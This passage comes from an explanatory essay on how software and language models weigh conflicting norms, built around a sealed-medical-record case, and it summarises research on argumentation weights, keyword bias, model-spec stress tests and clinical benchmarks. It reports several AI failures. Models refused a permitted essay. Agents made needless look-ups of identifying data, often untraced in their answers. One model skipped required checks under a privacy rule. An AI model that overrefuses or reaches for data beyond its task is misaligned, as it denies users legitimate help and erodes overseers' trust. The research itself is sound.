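GRACE, the design with the therapy assistant, lists both acts as permitted when its defaults are unranked and lets another part of the agent choose. This is reasonable if the claims really are equal, as with Marcus's two patients. The clinician's options differ because she cannot undo reading a record, but she can open a closed one at any time before she prescribes. Leaving it closed is therefore a sensible interim measure, but only until the patient takes the drug.

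To choose the less grave violation, a machine needs a measure of gravity. The weights in the table are attached to the norms, and a designer has to choose them in advance. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, try to avoid this by weighting only the facts. In their example, a care robot brings a patient medication that would very likely help, but the patient refuses it. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's well-being, favours giving the medication.

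The program finds one coherent solution for each principle. It then scores the facts on a scale of ten, giving 7 to the risk of harm without the medication and 9 to the strength of the refusal. Each act takes the score of the weakest fact that supports it, so withholding the medication outscores giving it, 9 to 7. The program can also keep both principles and support both acts, with an "inconsistency cost" of 7. Baldi and colleagues treat the result as a slight recommendation, which a human operator may override.

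This method has the advantage that the verdict depends on the circumstances. In the sealed record case, a possible rash would score lower than a possible death. But comparing 7 with 9 assumes that a point of risk matters as much as a point of reluctance. If the designers had scored risk out of twenty, giving the medication would have scored higher, 14 to 9. The choice of scales therefore ranks the two principles, although nobody stated a ranking. The method also needs a score for a patient whose wishes nobody knows.

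### Asking, and what it costs

Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change what the clinician does and the expected improvement is greater than the harm from the delay. On the scale of the weights, the expected improvement is q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller, where q is the probability that c is true. It is only 0.1 when nine patients in ten have clearance, as in the earlier example, and is highest, at 0.5, when clearance is as likely as not. If the harm from the delay is 0.2 on the same scale, she should ask in the second case but not in the first. This assumes that the answer is reliable and arrives before she has to act.

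Asking the patient can reveal c, and he may also agree once he hears why she wants to look. If he still refuses, she needs a ruling on which norm prevails, because another fact won't resolve the conflict.

### Referring the case, and doing nothing

A person who receives the case faces the same two norms as the machine. Referral helps if she knows something that the machine doesn't, or if she has the authority to decide. The message should therefore list the two norms, the missing information and the time remaining. The record has to be either open or shut until she replies, so a designer who chooses referral still has to choose what the machine does while it waits and what it does if nobody answers. With emergency access, the clinician opens the record first and someone reviews her decision later.

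If the software does nothing, the record stays closed, and a clinician who prescribes anyway breaches the duty to check. When c is true, this is the only violation that could have occurred, and keeping the record closed has not protected anyone's privacy.

If she also holds back the prescription, t is false and the duty to check doesn't apply. The closed record satisfies the privacy norm, so she complies with both norms. This is the best course if the patient can safely wait or can take another drug without this risk. But software that considered only these two norms would withhold every risky drug whenever it lacked clearance, however ill the patient was, because neither norm requires treating him. Once the hospital adds a duty to treat, the conflict returns for any patient who needs this drug now.

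The options work better in sequence than as alternatives. Suppose the patient can wait an hour. The software holds the prescription, keeps the record closed, and asks the patient and the records office about consent. If they can't settle the matter, it refers the case to someone with authority. If the hour runs out, the clinician commits the less serious violation, according to a ranking the hospital has published, and tells the patient what she did. Someone still has to decide how long the patient can wait, which requires judging the same harms that the weights represent.

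### Whether language models deliberate

Much of the software that now makes such judgments contains no formula like O(r | t). Language models first learn to produce text from examples. People then compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that this training produces shallow dispositions to respond in certain ways, without an ability to reason about norms. The outcome of a conflict, he argues, then depends on which disposition the wording of the request activates most strongly. People also answer on impulse, especially when tired or hurried, but they can stop and consider how much each norm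 matters in the circumstances. In Ross's terms, they can get from prima facie duties to a duty all things considered.

Millière sets four requirements for genuine deliberation. A system must reliably detect conflicts between norms, even in unfamiliar situations. It must assess how relevant and strong each norm is, resolve the conflict by weighing them explicitly, and then act on the result. He thinks "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, still fall short. In some of his examples from the model DeepSeek R1, the written steps mention a safety concern that has little effect on the answer.

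A few chosen examples show that this failure occurs, but not how often, and later models may do better. The method of training also doesn't rule out a general ability to weigh norms, since people too learn to deliberate partly through correction. The four requirements are still useful for comparing models with the formal systems. A program that minimises weighted violations weighs norms explicitly, and it acts on the result if its output controls the act. But it can't detect a conflict that depends on an exception nobody wrote down, whereas a language model might mention the exception and then ignore it.

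One could test a model by describing the sealed-record case twice with the same facts, stressing the drug's danger in one version and the patient's wish for secrecy in the other. If the verdict changes, the model is responding to emphasis and not to a reason.

### Obligations that come from the word "must"

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) measured the effect of much smaller changes in wording. They used about 445 everyday sentences, such as "I play with the boy's cars", and a similar number in which the speaker's role suggests a duty, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. They inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked models whether each sentence was deontic, which roughly means that it expresses an obligation. The table shows how often six of the models answered yes.

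| Model | Everyday, no keyword | Everyday, keyword | Role, no keyword | Role, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% | 6% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% | 23% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma 9B | 1% | 89% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% | 88% | 39% | 97% |

For comparison, 100 people each rated ten sentences, half of them with "must". The word raised their average rating of everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. Park and colleagues describe the scale as running from 0 to 5 in one place and from 1 to 5 in another, which makes the levels hard to compare but can't explain such a large difference between the two increases. GPT-4o also missed duties that people saw, rating the role sentences without a keyword 0.30 on average, compared with 3.11 for people.

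The wording of the question may explain part of the effect. "I must play with the boy's cars" does present playing as an obligation, even if nobody would hold the speaker to it. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a seventh model, Exaone, answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a keyword. Adding four worked examples and an instruction to reason also reduced the average rate for everyday sentences containing a keyword from 88 to 28 per cent, while the rate for role sentences stayed at 95 per cent.

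Park and colleagues also wrote 110 scenarios in which someone can't easily meet an obligation. In one, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls her out of town. Adding a keyword made little difference to the models' answers about whether she still had to go, and the differences had no consistent direction. The bias therefore seems to affect whether a model recognises an obligation, but there is no clear evidence that it affects how the model handles a conflict.

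This matters if a hospital uses a language model to translate its policies into logic. Policies often state duties in the present tense, as in "the clinician checks the record before prescribing", and use "should" for advice. A model with this bias could leave out the duty and turn the advice into O(A). The clinician would then get the wrong answer, even though every later step of the logic was valid.

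### Disagreement between models as a sign of a gap

Developers of language models write model specifications, which are documents that describe how a model should behave. The principles in a specification can conflict or leave cases open, just as a hospital's rules can. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems by finding requests on which models disagree.

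Researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between the two values in a pair. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered these requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores for whichever of the two values divided the models more. In over 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged substantially.

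Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models points to faults in the specification they are meant to follow. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification, using three language models as judges. In a random sample of scenarios, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 1.1 per cent of cases. The figure was 5.1 per cent in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly. If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. Some of these cases contained a contradiction. For example, under the specification, models should assume that users have good intentions but also avoid giving out risky information, so when a request has both legitimate and dangerous uses, either helping or refusing can be a violation.

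Disagreement is only a rough sign, however. In about 95 per cent of the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models, at least one answer passed. The judges agreed with each other only about 70 per cent of the time, partly because they read the principles differently. Agreement doesn't prove a text is sound either. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

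The incoherence test of Libal and colleagues is more thorough, since it covers every combination of known and unknown facts, but somebody first has to translate the rules into logic. Zhang and colleagues' method works on ordinary prose and might reveal an exception the translator would never have thought to include. A hospital could give several models its policy and the sealed-record case with c unknown. If some open the record and others leave it shut, the policy may well lack a rule about missing consent forms. The majority answer wouldn't supply that rule, because the models have no authority over the hospital and may share the same mistakes.

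### Asking and looking in clinical tests

Several tests from 2026 examine whether models look for missing medical facts. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested three models on 50 synthetic patients, each presented with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the available evidence. At each stage, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more item or refer the patient to a clinician. The models' choices differed in 137 of the 200 situations. With three quarters of the evidence, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92 per cent of cases. With all of the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more in half the cases, though nobody had told it that nothing was left.

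Asking didn't clearly improve Qwen's answers. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68 per cent of the time after receiving an item it had chosen and 57 per cent after a random item. It diagnosed 44 per cent of cases correctly with a chosen item and 38 per cent with a random one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and Wu compared these results with a version in which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. With the additional options, Qwen correctly diagnosed or referred 14 of the 32 cases it had misdiagnosed in that version, but it lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses. The data don't show which action was best in each situation, so a referral may have been wise even where Qwen would have been right.

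Other tests suggest that models stop asking too early. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models. The best reached 90.7 per cent diagnostic accuracy, but none scored above 29.4 per cent when it also had to take every required clinical action and ask every essential question. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases in three rounds. They obtained 57 per cent of the available diagnostic information in the first round and only 26 per cent in the third. Models that gathered more information were also more accurate, though better models may simply do both. But *MedClarify* (2026) found that missing facts raised diagnostic errors by up to 10 to 15 percentage points.

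In the sealed-record case, these tests correspond to finding out which drugs the patient takes. They don't show whether a model would notice that it needs to know c, which determines whether a norm applies. The results still support writing the duty to check as an explicit norm, because models can't be relied on to ask unprompted.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, come closer to the clinician's conflict. They gave five models clinical tasks with synthetic records and a tool that retrieves information identifying the patient. Only some of the tasks required that information. American law doesn't apply its "minimum necessary" standard to treatment, so they were testing a stricter rule that a hospital might impose on software.

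Three of the models looked up identifying information unnecessarily in 14 to 97 per cent of trials under the weakest privacy policy, and in 1 to 7 per cent under the strictest. These figures include trials in which the request pressed the models to look. Plain requests led to far less needless access. Claude Opus 4.8 never looked unnecessarily, but under the second-strictest policy, a rule meant to protect privacy made it neglect its duty to check, and it skipped 15.4 per cent of the look-ups that its tasks required.

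Under the strictest policy, between 48 and 93 per cent of the three models' needless look-ups left no trace in the final answer, so a hospital would have to inspect the access log to find them. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a benchmark of 1,182 cases, also covers both what information agents acquire and what they disclose.

Lee and colleagues then added a separate check that could block a look-up before it happened. They had Claude Opus 4.8 apply an explicit criterion of necessity to look-ups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed. It blocked all the unnecessary look-ups and only 0.6 per cent of the necessary ones. A simple rule based on the type of task made no errors, because Lee and colleagues had already labelled each type as needing identifying information or not. These results are encouraging for designs that keep the norms outside the language model, but they depend on knowing beforehand what a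 task requires. The clinician knows that she needs to learn what her patient takes, but she can't tell whether the sealed record contains the answer until someone opens it.
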